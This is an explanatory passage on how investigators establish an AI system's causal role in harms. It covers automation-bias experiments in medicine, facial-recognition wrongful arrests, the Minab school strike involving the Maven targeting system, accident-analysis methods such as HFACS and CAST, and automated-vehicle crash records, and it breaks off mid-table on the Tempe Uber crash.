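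When the program in the trial recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 149 of 344 cases (43%) without seeing the recommendation and in 173 of 335 (52%) after seeing it. The probability that one of those 173 decisions would have been different without the recommendation is therefore at least 0.16, although with this many cases, chance could put that minimum anywhere from almost zero to about 0.3. A defendant who blamed the program for a bail demand would need much stronger evidence from the case itself.

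Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the program alone would have been worse, because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have committed no crime if released. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on decisions, but some signs that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the program rated as risky. If so, these changes partly offset each other, and more decisions may have changed than the small average effect suggests.

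### Evidence about one decision

Group data give the investigator a starting estimate, which records of the decision itself can raise or lower. Here are the main kinds, with the most useful first:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement the person recorded before seeing the output | Whether the person's view changed afterwards | Something else may have changed it |
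| Times of viewing and deciding | Whether the output could have had an effect | The person may have read the output without using it |
| Overrides and edits | Whether the person resisted the output, and how far | Acceptance may be simple agreement |
| Notes from the time | The reasons the person gave before anything went wrong | Notes are short and often follow a template |
| Testimony | What the person noticed and thought | The person now knows the outcome and may face blame |
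| The person's other cases | Habits of reliance | A habit may not apply to this case |

If the doctor had written "possible sepsis, admit" at 15:05, opened the score at 15:11 and signed a discharge at 15:26, the score would be the most likely reason for the change. The investigator would still check for other causes in those 21 minutes, such as a phone call to a senior colleague. If the doctor had already written "dehydration, discharge" at 15:05, the score probably didn't change the decision.

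Few systems require users to record a judgement before they see the AI output. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane recommends that trainees read each case themselves before opening the AI output, and write a line whenever they disagree with it. Pesapane proposes this to protect patients and to reveal where a tool fails, but it would also give an investigator the best evidence on the list, and it would take only a few seconds per case.

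Viewing times are strongest as evidence that the output had no effect, such as when a doctor signed before opening the score. Even then, the doctor may have learned the score another way, perhaps from a nurse or a list on the ward's wall screen. A very short gap between viewing and deciding is harder to interpret. A doctor who signs four seconds after the score appears may have accepted it without further thought, or may have already decided and opened the score only because the software requires it.

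A person's notes may not show that they relied on an AI system, because they can follow its recommendation and explain the decision in their own words. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which researchers used a classifier to try to identify, from the doctors' notes alone, which consultations a chatbot had assisted. The classifier did little better than chance, which the researchers take as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. The result is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a comparison of many notes can't rule out that the chatbot changed a few diagnoses.

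Hindsight distorts testimony because once people know how a case ended, the ending seems more predictable than it was. The doctor may sincerely remember being worried and blame the score for removing the worry, or may insist that nobody could have suspected sepsis. Both accounts also serve the doctor's interests. Interviewers can reduce the problem by asking for a full account before they reveal that the lactate value was wrong. If the investigator has records of hundreds of the doctor's earlier cases, those records may be more reliable than the interview. A doctor who discharged every patient with a green score for a year, including several whom colleagues would have kept in, probably relied on the score that afternoon too.

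The investigator can also attempt a kind of human replay by giving similar doctors the woman's record, without the outcome, and showing a random half of them the false score. This tests the case itself instead of a group of roughly similar patients. However, the doctors will know they are being tested, and they won't have other patients waiting.

### Weight on advice

When a person gives a number before and after seeing the output, the investigator can measure how far they moved. Psychologists call the measure weight on advice:

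weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. Suppose the doctor first rates the woman's risk at 40 on the program's scale, sees the program's rating of 12, and revises the rating to 19. The weight is (19 − 40) ÷ (12 − 40) = 0.75.

A high weight doesn't always change the decision. If the doctor discharges patients whom they rate below 20, discharging this patient required a weight above 0.71. With a weight of 0.5, the rating would have dropped to 26 and she would have stayed. If the doctor had started at 22, a weight of 0.25 would have been enough. The investigator therefore needs the starting estimate and the threshold as well as the weight. The measure is undefined when the person already agrees with the advice, and it attributes the whole change in the rating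 to the advice even if a blood test result arrived in the meantime.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists, who each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong, according to the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the research, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

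The researchers made up the suggestions, and three in ten were wrong, so the results don't give an error rate for a real product. The researchers also compared good advice with bad, but an investigator usually wants to compare bad advice with none, since some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to rate anyway.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared readers' decisions with and without a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, most with long experience, read 60 cases unaided and read them again six weeks later with the AI. In the 14 cases in which the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer pauses on those images when readers had the AI. If the two rounds were comparable, the share of these cancers that readers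 missed rose from 29% to 61%, and the probability that a reader who missed one with the AI would have caught it unaided was at least 0.52.

The two rounds may not have been comparable. In the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers cleared 39% of the women in the second round, up from 21% in the first. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, interprets this as healthy scepticism towards false alarms. But if the readers had become more reluctant to recall women in the second round, they would also have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. A group that read the cases twice without the AI would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations. The readers also had little experience of working with AI.

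A simulation by Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, comes closest to the question an investigator faces. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctor could see them only in a randomly chosen subset. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who couldn't see it still gave the same first diagnosis in 38.8% of consultations, compared with 55.8% when they could see it.

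The formula gives a minimum probability of necessity of 0.30 for these figures. If the suggestions never steered a doctor away from a mistake, about 70% of the doctors who agreed with a wrong suggestion would have made the same error alone. The difference was not statistically significant, so the true minimum could be zero. Overall, the assistant raised the chance that a doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

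The measured rate of automation bias also depends on which cases researchers count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct assessment for a wrong AI answer in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. But this error is possible only when the person is right at first and the AI is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports those cases separately. In that study, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. In 48 of these, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17. That is 2% of all decisions but 35% of those in which the error was possible. The 35% is the relevant figure for an investigator who already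 knows that the output was wrong and the first judgement was right.

Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, and in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. This doesn't prove that the sources persuaded them, because physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to think a source supported it. Investigators still have reason to record which sources the screen displayed and which the user opened. Explanations may not protect users either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice did not remove the effect.

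Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI each diagnosed six written cases. Half received GPT-4o's advice unchanged, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The physicians were free to ignore the advice, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. Those given the flawed advice scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. These averages include the three cases without errors, so the harm in the three altered cases was probably larger.

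A warning at the right moment may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a warning on 72 physicians who received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in half of the cases. Some also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9 points). Investigators should therefore find out what warnings the screen displayed beside the output.

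These experiments deliberately include many more errors than a good product makes, and nobody's health depends on the answers. They show that wrong outputs can change expert decisions, including those of experts with decades of practice. The rates vary too much to replace evidence about the person who made a particular decision.

### When a match shapes the evidence that follows

An output can also change a decision indirectly, by changing the other evidence that the decision-maker sees. The clearest examples come from facial recognition. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A search program had compared a poor-quality frame from the shop's security video with a database of photographs and returned Williams's old driving licence picture as a possible match. The police put that picture in a line-up with five others, and a security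 contractor who had seen the thief only in the video picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

The match and the witness were not independent pieces of evidence, because the contractor who served as the witness had repeated the program's comparison of the same video with the same man's picture. A facial recognition search picks out people who resemble the image, so even an innocent match will look like the thief, and a witness is likely to choose that person because of the same resemblance.

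How the police found a suspect can affect how strongly a witness's identification points to guilt. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a suspect is guilty, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect from a line-up 60% of the time. If the police found the suspect through a tip about stolen goods, the witness might pick an innocent one only 10% of the time, and a pick would raise the probability of guilt to 86%. If a face search found the suspect, the witness might pick an innocent one 40% of the time because they resemble the culprit, and a pick would raise the probability only to 60%.

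To test whether a face match led to an arrest, an investigator has to imagine the case without the match and everything that followed from it. Without the face search, Williams's picture would never have been in the line-up, so the match was a but-for cause of his arrest even if the detective relied on the witness and gave the match no weight. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, the police agreed not to arrest people based on a face match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

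*Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (CBS News, 2026) counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee (TechSpot, 2026, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*). She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that the police treated a face match as sufficient grounds for arrest, without corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

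Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in Kentucky in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in November to dismiss his suit against the detective, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, the police department's own policy allowed face recognition matches to be used only as leads. If the allegations are right, the match led to the arrest, because the police had no other evidence that could have done so.

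If there is other evidence, the investigator can ask of each item whether the police would have had it, in the same form, without the match. Proof of where Osorio was that day passes this test because it would have existed whatever the program returned. A line-up built around the match fails, as does a second officer's opinion that the two faces look alike if the program selected the pair for their likeness. The EU rule that at least two people must confirm a biometric match therefore offers less protection than two independent checks would.

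The same problem can arise in the hospital if the triage nurse looked at the green 12 before writing "fit to go home". The note and the score appeared to be separate reasons to send the woman home, each sufficient on its own. But in that case, without the score, the nurse would not have written the note, and the doctor would have had a confused patient and no reassurance. The score would therefore be a but-for cause of the discharge, even if the doctor had read only the note.

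## Why do investigators look beyond a single cause?

Several things helped send the sepsis patient home, including the laboratory's new unit, the code that didn't check it, the green score and the nurse's note. An inquiry that stops at one of these leaves the others in place for the next patient. Accident investigators therefore look for every contributing factor, meaning anything that helped bring about the outcome, alone or with other factors. They have several methods, which can lead to quite different findings about the same event. The US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is hard to investigate with any of them because an AI system was reportedly involved and the most important records are secret.

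### What is known about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, more than 120 of them children, while some early reports gave 175 or more. The building was once part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy compound. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the compound by October 2016, and a football pitch beside the school by August 2017.

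Human Rights Watch (2026) examined satellite images from 4 March and found at least eight points of impact across the compound and the school. The damage at five of them suggested that a munition had come through the roof before exploding. A stray missile would not explain hits on so many separate buildings, and Amnesty concluded that guided weapons struck the school directly. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the strike and that the strike was a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact.

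The US military had still not officially accepted responsibility that month, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, although Turse (2026) had written in *Pentagon Report* in March that its early findings blamed a US "targeting error". A fuller inquiry also began in March, and its investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months but that its report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The report was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

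Most of what the public knows about the decision therefore comes from journalists. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises an account in the Los Angeles Times. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

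| Reported fact | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The target database still listed the school as a naval facility | Press accounts of the unpublished inquiry; the pattern of damage is consistent with it |
| An analyst recorded the change in 2019, in a tool with no link to the database | Press accounts of the unpublished inquiry |
| Military systems warned users that the information about the target was out of date | A CNN report in July |
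| Maven, the military's AI targeting software, recommended the site | Bloomberg, from unnamed officials |
| Planners had little time because President Trump wanted an overwhelming attack within days | Bloomberg, from unnamed officials |
| The Pentagon had cut the staff who work to protect civilians | Bloomberg, from unnamed officials, and an inspector general's report on those cuts |

These accounts may not be independent. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, responded to Bloomberg's questions about the database's flaws, and The Decoder includes that response in its summary of the Los Angeles Times article. Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times may therefore have shared some of their reporting.

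### Asking "why" five times

The simplest method is to keep asking why. Toyota made it famous in its factories, where five questions were usually enough. The investigator writes down the immediate cause of the event, checks the evidence for it, asks what caused that, and continues until the answer is something an organisation can change. For Minab, the questions might run like this:

1. Why did missiles hit a school? The school was on the target list as a naval facility.
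2. Why was it on the list? The database entry was more than nine years out of date.
3. Why had nobody corrected the entry? The analyst's note never reached the database.
4. Why not? The analyst's tool had no link to it.
5. Why not? The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people entering changes by hand, and its automated replacement is years late.

This inquiry ends with a delayed computer project. If the investigator had first asked why no reviewer noticed the school, the answers would have led to the rushed timetable and then to the president. Both sets of answers could be correct, but an investigator who followed only one would miss the recommendations that come from the other. The method works well for a stopped machine, which may have only one line of causes.

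A plausible explanation can also be wrong. The military used images of the site that were seven years old, according to the New York Times, but newer images alone might not have revealed the school. Images from 2019 should already have shown the dividing wall and the football pitch, and the analyst noticed the changes that same year. If the images really were that old, the reviewers needed somebody to compare them with earlier ones or explain what they showed.

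### Layers of defence

In 1990, the psychologist James Reason proposed a model in which an organisation has several layers of defence, each with weaknesses, and an accident happens when a hazard passes through a gap in every layer. He later compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. He distinguished active failures, which are mistakes by the people closest to the event, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that others created earlier, sometimes by decisions made years before. An investigator using this model lists the defences in order, finds the gap in each, and asks which latent conditions produced it.

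Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual checks on a fixed target. Analysts maintain a target list built up over decades, and military lawyers examine it. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers recheck each target and can request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if anything seems odd. US doctrine also provides for optional target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested it for the school strike.

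The number of checks matters less if they all depend on the same data. Suppose four checks each miss 10% of outdated entries. If the misses are independent, only one outdated entry in 10,000 passes all four (0.1⁴ = 0.0001). If the last three checks use the same database as the first, they may catch nothing more, and one outdated entry in ten could get through. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by the United States in the first 38 days of the war. If 1% of those targets had outdated entries, independent checks would let through 0.013 wrong targets on average, compared with 13 if the last three checks caught nothing more.

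The same reasoning applies to the fixes. The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. An AI check that compares each target with public maps would add a separate defence, but one that relies on the same database would probably repeat its mistakes.

### Sorting human factors with HFACS

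Reason's model doesn't specify what kinds of gap to look for, so Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), first for accidents in US naval aviation. It divides causes into four levels and 19 categories. Two or more analysts independently assign each finding to a category, starting with findings about the people closest to the accident and working upwards. They then compare their choices and settle any differences.

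| Level | What analysts look for | Possible finding at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and broken rules by the people closest to the event | Reviewers passed the site despite a reported warning about old data |
| Preconditions | Fatigue, poor tools, poor communication | Notes and targets were in separate systems, and reviewers had little time |
| Unsafe supervision | Bad planning, or known problems that supervisors left alone | A commander may have done without the optional vetting |
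| Organisational influences | Resources, procedures and culture | The Pentagon cut civilian-protection staff, and the database still had weaknesses that government auditors had criticised in 2020 |

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) gives analysts a shared list of categories for comparing hundreds of accidents. If half of a military's mistaken strikes involved poor communication between intelligence staff and planners, that would be a strong reason to connect the two groups' systems, regardless of the details of any one strike. But analysts using HFACS can only classify what the original investigators recorded. HFACS also treats software mainly as part of the environment in which people work, which fits poorly when the software itself recommends targets.

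### Tracing control with STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a different approach for complex systems that include software. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety depends on control. People, organisations and programs each direct the level below them and need feedback on whether their directions are working. Each also acts on a picture of the situation, which Leveson calls a process model. An accident can therefore happen even if every component works as intended, as when a planner follows the correct procedure with an outdated picture of a building.

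Her investigation method is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which has five steps:

1. Define the loss and the hazard behind it, and establish the events without assigning causes.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who directed whom and what feedback they received.
3. For each controller, find out what it did or failed to do, and why that seemed reasonable at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication, time pressure or changes that nobody assessed.
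5. Recommend changes, give somebody responsibility for each one, and check later whether it worked.

The third step is meant to counter hindsight. Here is how it might look for Minab, where the right-hand column contains guesses that an investigator would have to test in interviews:

| Controller | Control or feedback that appears inadequate | Why it may have seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | The note went into a tool that did not update the target database | The analyst may have assumed that recording the change was enough |
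| Managers of the database | Nothing forced them to recheck an old entry | Staff had to update a very large number of entries by hand |
| Target reviewers | They passed the site although the data were old | The entry and, reportedly, Maven's recommendation agreed |
| Commander | The vetting may not have taken place | Central Command had already reviewed its targets before the war |
| Pentagon leaders | They cut specialist staff and left little time for planning | They may have expected software to make up for both |

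An investigator using CAST would also examine feedback after the first missiles landed. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, found that Iranian news outlets were reporting an attack on a girls' school from 13:47. Further strikes on the area followed at about 14:30, and the group concluded that US forces had an opportunity to reassess the site in between. The investigator would ask whether anyone at Central Command was watching the Iranian news and had the authority to stop a strike because of it. The five questions above would not have led to this one, because they only trace how the school got onto the list.

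A CAST analysis takes much longer than the simpler methods and needs cooperation at every level, including from the most senior people. It also has no natural stopping point. An investigator could continue from the Pentagon to the congressional committees that funded the late database, so the inquiry's terms should state how far up it will go.

### Does a systemic analysis excuse everyone?

Critics object that systemic methods spread blame across so many people that nobody is held accountable. If the causes of the Minab strike include a late computer project, staff cuts, an optional check and a short timetable, everyone involved can blame someone else.

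Past strikes partly support this objection. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed 10 civilians in 2021, seven of them children. The United States called them a "tragic incident" and a "tragic mistake". The military disciplined 16 people over the first strike but brought no criminal charges. It punished nobody for the second, in which an official review had found a combination of errors and poor communication.

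Supporters of these methods reply that a good systemic analysis identifies the person or office responsible for each weak control. An inquiry that examined only the analyst or the reviewer would miss who cut the specialists and who decided how much time the planners had, even though those people had the most power to prevent the strike. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for AI in targeting, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the military had let targeting decline as a career for two decades. A commander can be accountable for the missing check even if that decline made checking harder.

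The reply is right about where to look, but a list of weak controls doesn't establish who acted wrongly. That takes a separate judgement about what each person knew and was obliged to do. The UN mission made such a judgement about US forces, concluding that they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. Officials told Reuters that the Pentagon's inquiry could lead to discipline, so witnesses have a reason to be careful about what they admit. After aircraft accidents, the US Air Force avoids this problem by holding a confidential safety investigation and a separate one whose findings can be used in legal proceedings.

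### Two accounts of Maven's role

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines data from many sources for planning strikes. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and recommend weapons and fuel. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system draws on more than 179 data feeds, and that language models increased the number of targets it could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000.

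In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that human error, not AI, was responsible for the strike. They believed the compound was probably on the old list of fixed targets, and that people had missed the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings. By their account, AI mainly helps the military with unknown or moving targets, and might have caught the mistake if anyone had used it to check.

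Almost all of these sources are unnamed, and much of what they describe is how such a target "would have been" chosen and reviewed in normal practice. That is weaker evidence than knowledge of how this target was chosen and reviewed. Shanahan, whom Albergotti quotes by name, spoke about the balance between people and machines and the danger of relying too much on machine outputs, but did not say who caused the strike.

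Bloomberg's account of 18 September also relies on unnamed officials, but it appeared much later in the inquiry. The officials described a series of preventable failures, including gaps in information about the site, cuts in civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

The two accounts agree on more than their headlines suggest. In both, people left the entry out of date, and relying too much on a program is also a human error. The accounts disagree mainly about whether Maven affected the choice of target or how carefully people checked it. The later account deserves more weight because its sources could draw on months of investigation, although officials may also find it convenient to put some of the blame on software.

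Other claims went beyond the evidence. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, stated as fact in March that Maven's recommendations had contributed to the attack. An AI system wrote the summary, and the monitor warns readers not to treat its contents as the OECD's official view. Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, complained that the public debate was about whether Claude had chosen the school, when the military had planned its strikes with Maven. Claude was part of Maven, as The Decoder notes, but none of these accounts connects Claude with the school.

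Critics also cite Maven's accuracy. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that it identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30% in bad conditions, according to Air Force Times. Those figures measure how well Maven recognises objects in images. At Minab, the database had the building's location right, and the mistake was about its use, so the figures are of little help in explaining this strike.

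### What the public evidence answers

Nobody outside the military can yet establish whether Maven performed as designed, because its specification is secret. The database appears to have returned exactly what analysts had entered, in which case it worked correctly on outdated data. If CNN's report is accurate, at least one system detected that the information was old. Whether Maven malfunctioned depends on whether its specification required it to reject targets based on old information or pass the warning on.

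If Maven made a recommendation, the outdated database entry is the most likely reason for it. A program that treats the database as authoritative would identify the school as a naval building. But Maven draws on many other feeds, and one of them might have pointed to the same place. Maven may also have recommended the whole compound, leaving a person to choose the individual buildings. These explanations would require different fixes, and the public evidence is not enough to distinguish between them.

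Whether the recommendation changed the decision depends on what it is compared with, as it did with the sepsis score. If the site was already on the list for the first day, commanders might have attacked it without any recommendation from Maven, and the recommendation would then fail the but-for test. If Maven had identified the building as a school, the strike would probably not have happened, since military experts told Albergotti that a known school would have come off the list. Without Maven, the military could not have prepared so many targets so quickly, and it might have left this one for later or examined it for longer.

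Software can weaken a review without producing a wrong output. Suppose 50 reviewers work 12 hours a day for the two days before an attack. They can spend 72 minutes on each target if there are 1,000, but about 14 minutes if there are 5,000. Manson told GZERO Media that the speed of the process was eroding the military's ability to cross-check. The number of people who reviewed the Minab targets and the time they spent are not public.

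David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person who makes the final decision may still be following a recommendation.

Maven's influence is easier to see in an earlier strike. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most of the surveillance was directed at al-Baghdadi's compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were friends driving home from work, but the military rejected his claim of harm.

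Without the detection, the commander might never have known about the vehicle, so the detection was probably a but-for cause of the attack. But there was a vehicle, and the detection may have been entirely correct. If Barakat's account is true, the error was in deciding that the people inside were a threat. At Minab, by contrast, there are clear signs of wrong information but much weaker evidence that an AI output led to the strike.

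### Records that would settle AI's role

The military probably holds most of the evidence that would answer these questions. The EU's AI Act could not compel it to keep or disclose any, because the Act excludes military systems. An independent investigator with security clearance would need these records:

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The database entry, with every edit and warning | How old the information was, and who had been told |
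| Target lists from earlier war plans | Whether the site was a target before Maven was involved |
| Maven's version, inputs and ranked results for the site | Whether it recommended the school or the whole compound, and on what data |
| Any text a language model wrote about the site | Whether Claude or another model contributed |
| What each reviewer's screen displayed, and for how long | Whether anyone saw the warning or the recommendation before approving the site |
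| Requests for vetting, and the lawyers' notes | Which checks took place |
| Messages between the morning and afternoon strikes | Whether news of the school reached anyone who could stop further attacks |

With a preserved copy of the software and its data, the investigator could also replay the case twice, once with the old entry and once with a corrected one. Central Command has changed its procedures since February, so a test on the current system could produce misleading results.

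Records of other targets would show how closely people checked Maven's work. If reviewers had rejected 200 of 1,000 recommendations before the first day of the war, they would evidently have been examining them, and Minab would look more like an isolated miss. If they had rejected only two, either the recommendations were very good or the review was a formality. To find out which, the investigator could give a random sample of the approved targets to new analysts with up-to-date images and public maps, and count how many they would have removed.

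## How are crashes of automated vehicles investigated?

When an automated car has a serious crash in the United States, the kind of evidence that remains secret in the Minab case often becomes public. The car records what its sensors detected and what its software planned, and the company behind it must report the crash to a federal regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, can then examine the data and publish its findings. Few other fields that use AI have all of this, so crash reports are among the most detailed public accounts of how an AI system contributed to harm.

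### What the car records

An investigator may find three kinds of record:

| Record | What it stores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, pedals, seat belts and airbags for some seconds around a crash | What the software detected and planned |
| Data storage system for automated driving | The time at which the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision | What the sensors detected |
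| The developer's own log | Sensor data, the software's label for each object, and predicted and planned paths | Varies, because the developer chooses the contents |

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves its data when the car's speed changes suddenly. US rules long specified five seconds of data before the crash, with two readings a second. A 2024 amendment raises this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in the countries that apply it, requires a second kind of recorder, whose data can show whether the person or the system was driving. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations.

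Investigators can learn why the software acted as it did only from the developer's log. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the car's standard Volvo modules held between 8 and 15 seconds of data, while Uber's log covered the whole 39-minute trip on public roads. Investigators checked the speeds and movements in the two records against each other, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

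### The duty to report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Its 2021 Standing General Order requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes, according to NHTSA's request to renew the order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises.

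A crash can be reportable if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. A rule that counted only systems active at the moment of impact would have missed the Tempe crash, because the operator switched the system off by grabbing the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

NHTSA relaxed the order, effective 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, instead of one. They must report a Level 2 crash only if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Previously, they also had to report one if the car was towed away. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports argues that the department should have strengthened the programme instead. In 2026 NHTSA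 proposed to extend and modify the order again, and took comments until 25 June.

The reports are a poor basis for ranking manufacturers. A company whose cars automatically transmit data learns of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. The reports also do not include the distance each fleet has driven. They cover only crashes, so a driverless car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not have to be reported.

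### How the NTSB works with companies

The NTSB investigates road crashes under the same no-blame rules as air accidents. It invites organisations with relevant knowledge to join an investigation as parties and supply data and technical staff, but the NTSB directs the work and writes the conclusions. In the Tempe investigation, an NTSB investigator chaired the group that studied the car's software, according to the agency's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

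When a company takes part in an NTSB investigation as a party, investigators have access to employees who understand the system, but the company has an interest in the result. The NTSB can remove a party that breaks the rules. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California because the company had published information about the crash that investigators had not yet checked.

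An NTSB preliminary report usually takes about 30 days and a final report 12 to 24 months, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. After the Tempe crash, for example, it asked NHTSA to require safety assessments from companies that test automated cars on public roads, and NHTSA (2020) replied by letter.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

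On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The software was driving, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. Uber's data and the video from inside the car produced this timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
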